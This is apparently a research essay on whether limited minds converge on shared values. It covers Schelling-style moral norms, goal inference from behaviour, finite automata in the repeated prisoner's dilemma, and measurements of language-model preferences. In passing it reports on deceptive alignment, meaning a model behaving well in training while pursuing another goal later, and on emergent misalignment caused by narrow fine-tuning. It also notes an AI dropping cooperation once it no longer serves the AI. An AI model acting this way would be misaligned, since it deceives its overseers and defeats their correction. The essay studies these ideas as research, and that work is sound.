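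This argument is more persuasive about agents with many vague aims than about agents with a single clear one. Someone who wants to be a good parent, a loyal friend and a fair employer has to work out how these aims fit together, and may come to care about more people by doing so. An agent that only wants to count sand has very little to reconcile. It could recognise that its future selves and its neighbours are much the same kind of thing, and still care about both only as far as they count sand.

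### Norms that many civilisations could guess

Andrew Critch, one of Turner's co-authors, bases his argument on simplicity. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), he asks which moral verdicts a vast range of civilisations would choose if they were all trying to give the same answer. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such games. For example, two people who have to meet in Paris but can't communicate will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to think of it.

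Critch's main example is whether stealing is good or bad. Any group that makes plans needs some stability in who controls what, so there is a short argument that stealing is bad. It is much harder to describe a successful civilisation whose main norm is that stealing is good. Intelligent beings would notice this difference and expect others to as well, so most would answer "bad". Critch argues similarly that mutually beneficial trade is good. In an earlier essay, *Acausal normalcy*, he claimed that some concepts are about as simple as paperclips but far more widely valued.

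This is very close to Minsky's argument, with norms in place of numbers. However, Critch distinguishes recognising a norm from endorsing it or obeying it. In one of his examples, about 1% of beings follow a norm, nearly all the rest have no norm on the subject, and almost nobody follows the opposite norm, yet the norm could still be the answer everyone would guess. So if Critch is right, aliens would know that we expect them not to steal, but might steal from us anyway.

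The answer may also depend on the wording of the question. A reader commenting on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* imagines a civilisation that is happy to rob outsiders. It might agree that "stealing is bad" is the natural answer to Critch's question, but find the question unnatural. The reader thinks that if one asked separately about insiders and outsiders, the natural answers would be that robbing insiders is bad and robbing outsiders is good. Critch responds that such a civilisation could still see that larger groups need the same rule. But his definition of stealing already excludes stable predation and parasitism, which are among the most successful ways of living on Earth.

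He also argues that agents that follow the norms gain partners and avoid constant conflict. These reasons are instrumental, and Armstrong points out that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once it no longer served the AI's purpose. Bostrom describes one way to make cooperation last longer. An agent that others can inspect might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, because others would then trust it with better deals. In this case a shared subgoal produces a shared final goal, but only among agents that can read and alter each other's goals. Even then, the sand counter could add promise-keeping to its goals and still want to count sand.

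### Good values as an attractor

The researcher davidad, who directs a programme on safe AI at the British research agency ARIA, goes further. He told Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, that good values are an attractor, a state towards which minds with suitable starting points move as they reflect. He thinks this attractor exists independently of human minds. His explanation, which is highly speculative, is that minds throughout many universes settle on the same policy about which worlds to simulate. In *Dialogue*, a debate between davidad and Gabriel Alfour, the opposing view is that neither humans nor language models have yet discovered any such general concept of good, and that our morals fail badly outside familiar situations.

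A concession by davidad is more useful here than his theory. He suggests that the starting points that lead to good values take a lot of information to specify, perhaps gigabits, so they have very little weight under a simplicity prior. A gigabit is a billion bits, while the simplest A-machine above takes about 13. If he is even roughly right, a search for simple things would not find good values the way it finds counting. He also gives AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, as an example of skill without any moral sense.

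*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* (2026), a personal essay, similarly claims that cooperation is the normal result of greater intelligence, at least in systems descended from language models. The author accepts that orthogonality is logically possible. The essay draws on the biologist Michael Levin, who studies how cells pursue goals together, and compares an AI with a single selfish goal to a cancer cell that has stopped cooperating with the body.

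The comparison with cells is weaker than it seems, because cells in a body share nearly all their genes and usually die if the body dies, so they have an unusually strong reason to cooperate. Their cooperation also doesn't stop the bodies they form from eating one another. Repeated games and language models provide evidence about how often cooperation wins, but even if it always won, agents might cooperate only as a means to other goals.

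### Many goals for the same behaviour

Aliens who had traded fairly with their neighbours for a thousand years might care about fairness, or only about what they gain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't settle such a question, however much we observe, and that adding a preference for simple explanations doesn't settle it either.

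They divide an agent into a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the agent's policy:

p(R) = π.

We observe only an agent's policy, which cannot by itself rule out any goal. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, since a planner could ignore the reward function and always output the same policy.

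Consider someone who plays chess every day and always loses. She may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Three other explanations fit any behaviour whatever:

- She has no goals, and her planner is a fixed habit that produces exactly these moves.
- She wants to make exactly the moves she makes, and plans perfectly.
- She wants to avoid exactly those moves, and always does the opposite of what she wants.

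Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favours such strange explanations. A short program can work out the behaviour from any planner and reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour. Each explanation on the list takes only a few more bits to describe than the behaviour does. A sensible account of what the chess player wants and where she goes wrong contains extra information, so it will usually be more complex.

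The sensible account also has an exact opposite. Let −R be the reward function that reverses every value in R, and let −p be the planner that reverses whatever reward function it receives and then plans as p does. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

because the two reversals cancel. Anyone who has a program for R can make one for −R by adding an instruction to multiply by −1. If that instruction takes five bits, the complexities of R and −R differ by at most five bits, and a simplicity prior favours one over the other by a factor of at most 32. The same reasoning applies to p and −p. Since both explanations predict the same behaviour, further observation can never widen the gap.

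Armstrong and Mindermann think that any reasonable programming language can express operations such as reversal briefly. They conclude that anyone who infers goals from behaviour needs assumptions about how the agent plans. They see two problems with assuming that a mind plans as well as its time and memory allow. This seems extremely difficult to do in practice, and it would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they aren't. People can agree about each other's goals because they share assumptions about what a sensible person wants, and aliens may not share them.

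If an agent plans well, a goal R and its reverse −R lead to opposite behaviour, but they are almost equally simple. "Reduce suffering" and "increase suffering" differ by a few bits in any language that can express both and has a short word for "not". If limited minds settled on simple goals, they would have about as much reason to settle on the reverse of a good goal as on the good goal itself. Something else, such as natural selection or training, has to favour one of them.

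### Simplicity and counting in AI training

Researchers disagree about how these ideas apply to training AI systems, where the goals are not random but nobody writes them down exactly. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argued in an article for IEET, a technology think tank, that limited computing power gives some reason for optimism. He considers a learner that grows from below human intelligence to about the human level, has little computing power to spare, and has teachers who consistently instil human values in everyday situations. He argues that it will probably come to hold those values sincerely, because that is simpler than pretending, which requires keeping track of both the truth and the lie.

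Evan Hubinger, who studies how AI systems acquire goals, has argued almost the opposite. A capable system will learn what its trainers want whatever its own goals are, because this helps it predict the world. If it has some other long-term goal, it can work out that it should behave well during training and pursue that goal later. Almost any long-term goal would give it this reason to behave well, including very simple ones, while a sincere system must have the particular goal its trainers intended. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has examined a related counting argument: far more goals would lead a system to pretend than would make it sincere, so, other things being equal, training is more likely to produce a pretender. He gives this some weight but doesn't treat it as decisive.

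Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, replied that counting in this way would also prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has to learn a yes-or-no function of seven binary inputs, which has 128 possible cases. If it sees 64 of them in training, about 18 quintillion (2⁶⁴) functions fit what it has seen, and only one of those is right about all the other cases. Counting these functions equally suggests that the network will do no better than chance on new cases. In practice, networks often do well, because training doesn't choose among functions at random.

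Defenders of the worry can answer that one should weight functions by simplicity instead of counting them equally, which makes the success of networks unsurprising. But then they can no longer rely on the huge number of bad functions that fit the training data, and have to explain why the simplest function that fits is a bad one. Critics have continued to press this point in more recent exchanges.

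Whether a sincere system is simpler than one that only pretends to share human values depends on what the system has already learned. A sincere system needs human values as its goal, while a pretender needs a different goal and enough knowledge of human values to imitate them. If the system already has that knowledge, sincerity requires only a pointer to it, which may take more or fewer bits than a short goal such as "make copies of this pattern". Goertzel's liar has more to keep track of, but the extra work is mostly planning, which may not be a burden for a system with spare computing power. His argument is therefore strongest for learners that are short of resources.

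In 2026 davidad used the same idea to argue for optimism. He told Vals that good values would be almost impossible to reach by rewarding a network that starts from random settings. But a language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which he thinks contains enough information to bring it near the right starting point. In algorithmic information theory's terms, human values may need a very long description on their own but only a fairly short one given that writing. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* adds that nobody has described how training could erase the values a model learns from human writing while preserving the abilities it learns from the same source.

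However, a system can know human values without having them as goals. Human writing also describes cruelty and deceit in detail, so learning from it makes bad goals simple as well as good ones. And if language models do come to share our values because they learned from our writing, their values and ours converge because they have a common source. An alien machine that learned from alien writing could easily arrive at alien values, even if it had the same time and memory as our models.

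### How a rival goal fails

Minsky's argument works best for arithmetic because every agent has tasks that bad arithmetic would spoil. A trader who believes that 20 and 30 make 60 will promise more sacks of grain than she has. She will run out whether she wants to feed her children, build a temple or ruin a competitor. Minds with completely different aims can therefore discover the mistake by their own standards, and all of them will have a reason to correct it.

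A final goal has no such test. If a mind whose goal was to count sand switched to calculating pi, it would fail by the standard of its old goal and succeed by that of its new one. A mind that counts sand and a mind that calculates pi each think the other's work is a waste of energy. More time and memory would help each do its own work better, but wouldn't show either that its goal was wrong.

Survival is the most promising neutral test of final goals, because agents whose goals lead them to die out leave the world to others. But shared subgoals weaken this test. A competent agent that wants to count sand and one that wants to calculate pi will both protect themselves, gather fuel and make allies to further their goals, so they may survive equally well. Final goals might still affect survival if competition were so fierce that spending any energy on counting or calculating put an agent at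 a disadvantage. Agents that wanted only to spread would then have an edge, unless the others were patient enough to put off counting and calculating until they had won.

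## Experiments on cooperation and values

Making allies is a subgoal that agents with very different final goals could share. Game theorists have studied a simple form of it by pairing small machines in games where each can gain by cheating. This work is the nearest counterpart to Minsky's search with Bobrow, because researchers can list the machines in order of size and penalize their complexity. Language models provide another kind of evidence, because nobody writes out their preferences in advance and researchers can measure which ones they acquire in training.

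### Small machines in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses these scores:

| Your move | Score if the other cooperates | Score if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who meet only once will therefore both defect and score 0, although each would have scored 2 if both had cooperated. If the game repeats forever, each player can respond to what the other did earlier.

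Rubinstein's players choose finite automata, which are like Turing machines without a tape: an automaton's only memory is its current state. Each state prescribes a move, and the next state depends on the other player's move. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs two states, while always defecting needs one.

| Machine | State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
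|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| Always defect | 1 (start) | Defect | 1 | 1 |

Two copies of tit for tat cooperate in every round and average 2 points a round. Against tit for tat, always defect scores 3 points in the first round and 0 in every later round, so its average over an endless game is 0.

If using more states doesn't reduce a player's payoff, a vast range of behaviour can be an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. The machines can follow almost any schedule of moves that gives both players more than 0 on average, and defect forever against a player who departs from the schedule.

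### A small charge for each state

Rubinstein then adds a tiny penalty for every state a machine has, even if it never uses that state. Players still care first about their average score, but they prefer the smaller of two machines with the same score.

This fee undermines tit for tat. When two copies play each other, neither ever enters its second state, the one that defects, so each player can save the fee by deleting it. That leaves a machine that always cooperates. The best reply to this machine is to defect every time, and the best reply to constant defection is to defect too. Rubinstein proves that no other machine can produce steady mutual cooperation either, if players may change their machines in any round.

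Players can still take turns. Suppose both use a machine that defects in state 1 until the other player cooperates, then moves to state 2, cooperates once and returns to state 1. If one player starts in state 1 and the other in state 2, they alternate between scoring 3 and −1, so each averages 1. A player who refuses to cooperate on their turn scores 0 from then on, because the other machine stays in state 1 and keeps defecting. This punishment needs no extra state, since the machine already uses state 1 to take turns.

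The players need not take equal numbers of turns. If one defects in two rounds out of three and the other defects in the third, their average payoffs are 5/3 and 1/3 points a round. Apart from constant defection, every solution in Rubinstein's model splits 2 points a round between the players, and almost any split is possible as long as both get something. The fee therefore rules out most of the original equilibria but leaves infinitely many. Two minds short of memory might both arrive at taking turns and still disagree about who gets which turns.

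### How the limit works matters

*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) analyses a version in which both players choose their machines at the start, which makes steady cooperation possible again. One such machine defects until the other player defects, then cooperates until the other defects, and then starts again. Two copies of it both defect in the first round and cooperate from then on. Neither player gains by switching to a one-state machine, since always cooperating would average −1 against this opponent and always defecting would average 1.5. But if players could change machines later, both would want to delete the defecting state after the first round.

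*Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) proves that if players are penalized for using memory and can choose their machines at random, the full range of equilibrium payoffs returns. A theorem that seemed to show that simplicity narrows the outcomes to a few therefore depends on exactly how players choose their machines and how memory is penalized.

A cap on memory can favour cooperation. If both players know that a game will last 100 rounds, they should defect in the last one, since nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning works back to the first round. But a machine with too few states to count to 100 can't identify the last round. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* proves that bounds on machine size can justify cooperation in such a game.

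*Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* simulates the evolution of machines playing games of fixed length. The population often defected at first but evolved to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when the simulation penalised large machines, but survived when it instead penalised machines for switching states often. Minsky's premise that minds have limited resources isn't enough to predict whether they will cooperate, because it leaves open which of these limits they face.

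### Populations that never settle

In 1992, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson defined evolutionary stability in a way that takes complexity into account. For example, with Rubinstein's scores, a few tit-for-tat players can spread among many defectors. They lose one point at the start of each game against a defector, which makes no difference to their average score over an endless game, and they earn 2 points a round when they meet each other. But once everyone plays tit for tat, a penalty for complexity favours the simpler machine that always cooperates, which defectors can exploit.

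The machine that opens by defecting is safer, because it can't drop a state without losing points. But it spreads among defectors only once it makes up more than half of the population. Another two-state machine, which defects once and then always cooperates, can also replace it. The two score the same against each other, so the second can become common by chance, and it has no defence against defectors.

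Such weaknesses are general. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) reports that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable, which would require it to outperform every rare mutant. Many are neutrally stable, meaning that no rare mutant can outperform them. But a mutant that does equally well can still spread by chance and allow a third strategy to invade that otherwise could not.

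*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes simulations of this process. The simulations use Rubinstein's scores with one point added to each. After every round, a game continues with probability 0.75, so it lasts four rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then earn an average of 12 points each per game. A defector can't invade directly because it earns only 7 against tit for tat, 4 in the first round and an average of 3 in total after that. A player who always cooperates also earns 12 against tit for tat, so such players can become common by chance. If they make up more than 5/9 of the population, a defector will do better than everyone else, because it earns an average of 16 points against each of them.

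Defection can collapse in a similar way. A machine that defects first and then copies the other player does exactly as well as the defectors around it. Once these copying machines exceed about 26% of the population, a machine that cooperates twice before it starts copying can spread.

The simulations begin with a population of, for example, 512 or 1,024 defectors. Every generation, the program pairs the automata at random and lets them play. It then draws a new population, in which each automaton's chance of leaving offspring is proportional to its score. About one automaton in 10,000 mutates by gaining or losing a state, changing a move or changing a transition. An automaton can have any number of states, with no penalty for extra ones, but García and van Veelen chose mutation rates that stop the automata from growing indefinitely.

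The average score would be 1 point a round if everyone defected and 3 if everyone cooperated, but it keeps rising and falling instead of settling at either level. Large populations spend nearly all their time at equilibria but keep moving from one to another. Invasions by way of a neutral mutant account for more than 80% of these moves in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

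García and van Veelen conclude that greater intelligence would not end the cycles, because their proof covers every deterministic strategy, including those no computer could carry out. They think the level of cooperation depends more on which mutations are likely. Their result counts against the idea that competition leads all populations to one norm. It is weaker evidence about the effects of limited time and memory, because the simulations do not penalize machines for being large.

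These machines can cooperate without valuing cooperation for its own sake. Rubinstein's players try to score points and cooperate only when doing so helps their score. An evolved automaton has a rule table but no separate record of goals. The machine that always cooperates comes closest to treating cooperation as an end, because it cooperates whatever the other player does, but this also makes it the easiest to exploit. In these games, the cooperation that lasts for a while depends on threats, so it is better described as a means to an end.

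### Broad changes from narrow training

The researchers who design these games decide in advance what counts as a gain. A language model instead acquires its dispositions in training, so researchers can ask whether training favours some dispositions because they are simpler.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues took a model that already behaved safely and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on computer code with security flaws. As Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recount in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), this narrow training can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored", an effect called emergent misalignment. One flawed program checks that a web address belongs to a certain company, but a dot in its pattern matches any character, so some of an attacker's addresses would pass.

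Turner, Soligo and colleagues note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the discovery of emergent misalignment was published found the result highly surprising. The team also built new training sets, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Models trained on these sets also become broadly misaligned, and their answers are more coherent than those of models trained on flawed code.

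The change is broad but uneven. Zhang and colleagues asked fine-tuned models each test question 50 or 100 times and had other language models rate the answers. Average harmlessness ratings ranged from 73 for some questions to 99 for others, with higher ratings meaning less misalignment. A model can therefore become much worse in some conversations while behaving almost normally in others.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions on a public website, one on the highest-rated answer to each question and the other on the lowest-rated. Both became broadly misaligned, but the low-rated answers had the larger effect. The difference must come from the answers, since the questions were the same. Almost any further training can erode a model's earlier safety training, so some of the misalignment that both models showed may come from that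 loss rather than from a newly learned disposition.

### Why a general change may be easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything, since both fit the training data. Zhang and colleagues write that Soligo, Turner and others found the general solution much easier for training to reach, as measured by its efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if it fits the data with a small change to the network, and stable if small disturbances to the network don't spoil the fit. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the general solution consistently achieved a lower loss, or training error, on the narrow task.

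Program length can help explain this. The narrow rule needs a condition, "if the question is about medicine", that the general rule doesn't need, so a simplicity prior would favour the general rule. What the network has already learned also matters. If it already distinguishes good advice from bad, it may need only a small adjustment to give bad advice, whereas limiting that adjustment to one subject requires an additional mechanism.

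Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to produce a narrower solution through training. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. They hoped to find a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but left the model better behaved elsewhere. The differences between runs were small and shrank as the number of test questions grew. This fits the claim that training tends to produce the general solution, but it doesn't prove that no narrow one exists, because the researchers varied only the training schedule and all their runs may have reached the same solution.

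### Limits on how general the change is

Other experiments cast doubt on whether the models learn one general disposition. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested fine-tuned models on 822 prompts from real conversations. Before the fine-tuning, they measured how far the original model's internal response to each prompt was from its average internal response to the training examples. The greater this distance, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

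The form of the training examples also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and flawed code as advice, while keeping the content the same. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. A rule as simple as "be harmful" should not depend so much on the format a model learned it in.

The researchers then compared the directions in which fine-tuning had shifted the models' internal activity. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, medical and financial advice scored 0.77, while medical advice and flawed code scored −0.04. When they removed the flawed-code direction from a model trained on medical advice, the model became more misaligned. So the networks may have learned several different changes that all look like bad character from the outside.

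These measurements are rough because a language model scored how harmful the answers were, and its scores correlated at only 0.60 with the researchers' own ratings of 200 answers. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect to be fragile. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed enough to undo the misalignment at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, researchers could repeatedly misalign and then realign the models.

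The best-supported conclusion is that training can favour a broad change over a narrow one when the broad change is easier to make, and that the kind of broad change depends on the examples. A preference for compact solutions doesn't explain why a model would become harmful rather than kind. In the chemistry experiment, better answers to the same questions led to less misalignment, which supports this conclusion.

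### Preferences that grow more alike

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of 23 language models of different sizes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked the models which of two they would prefer. They usually asked about each pair ten times, and they used both orders because models sometimes favour an option for its position.

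They then gave each outcome x a utility with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and chose the values that best predicted the model's answers. The predicted chance that a model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell curve falls below a value. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

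Larger models gave more coherent answers. An incoherent model might prefer a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The largest models also chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

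Mazeika and colleagues also compared the lists of utilities for every pair of models and found that the models' preferences became substantially more alike as their scores rose on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Among models with similar scores, the utilities varied less when the scores were high. The researchers suggest that the cause is the large amount of training text the models share, and they compare the result to the way large networks' representations of facts become more alike.

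### Other reasons for the agreement

Some of the convergence could come from the increase in coherence. Suppose all models had the same underlying preferences but small ones answered more erratically. If half the variation in two small models' measured utilities were noise, their expected correlation would be 0.5. With 10% noise, it would be 0.9. The preferences would seem to converge even though they had not changed. Averaging many answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove errors that repeat from one answer to the next.

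The choice of outcomes also affects how much the models agree. Nearly everyone prefers less poverty to an asteroid strike, so some agreement requires only that models interpret the question correctly. All 23 models had also been trained to act as helpful assistants, which could make their answers similar even if their earlier training had not. They all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models might show a different trend.

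The answers may not express preferences. When a model picks whichever option is labelled A, even after the options are swapped, Mazeika and colleagues treat it as indifferent between them. They found that averaging over the two orders predicts other answers better, and that GPT-4o's preferences change little with the language or wording of the question. These results are good evidence that the answers are stable, but a model that gives a stable answer to a question about asteroids may not act on it.

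The measured utilities also combine final and instrumental goals. A model may give "You receive $500,000" a high utility because money is useful. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 20 simple scenarios in which some situations make a good result more likely than others do. The larger the model, the more closely the value it gave a situation matched the value of the results that situation led to, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. Models that learn the same facts about cause and effect should therefore agree more about means, even if their final goals still differ.

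Some of the results don't seem to come from either simplicity or usefulness. In one comparison, GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. Counting all lives equally would be simpler, and the unequal weights have no obvious purpose. Larger models' answers were also more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, although coercion could help with many goals. Both results are easier to explain by the text the models learned from and how their developers trained them.

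Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences without changing its size. They simulated a citizens' assembly, using language models with profiles drawn from American census data, and fine-tuned a small model on about 10,000 of the assembly's choices. On new questions, the model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### Separating shared text from scarcity

An experiment could separate the effects of shared text from those of scarcity by varying each independently. Researchers could write two large bodies of text about the same imaginary world, with the same facts about cause and effect. In one, people would admire those who save for the future, and in the other, those who give everything away. The researchers could then train models of several sizes from scratch on each text, with no human writing in common, and ask them about outcomes that neither text mentions.

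If values come from text, the two groups should remain different at every size, and larger models should match their own text more closely. If limited capacity determines values, the groups should become more alike as the models get smaller, and they should share preferences simpler than those in either text. The researchers would have to measure each model more than once and correct for noise, since the smallest models would be erratic. They would also have to compare outcomes that were equally useful in the imaginary world, to avoid mistaking agreement about means for agreement about ends.

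In a stricter version of the experiment, the second text would condemn exactly what the first one praises. A goal and its reverse are almost equally simple, so if the two groups ended up with opposite values, the difference would have to come from the texts.

Fine-tuning would take less computation than training from scratch. It often changes only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so researchers could teach models two opposite sets of preferences using adapters of several sizes. But a very small adapter might leave both sets of models close to the original model's preferences, which could be mistaken for convergence. To tell the difference, researchers would need to start from several models with different preferences and check whether tight limits moved them all towards the same preferences.
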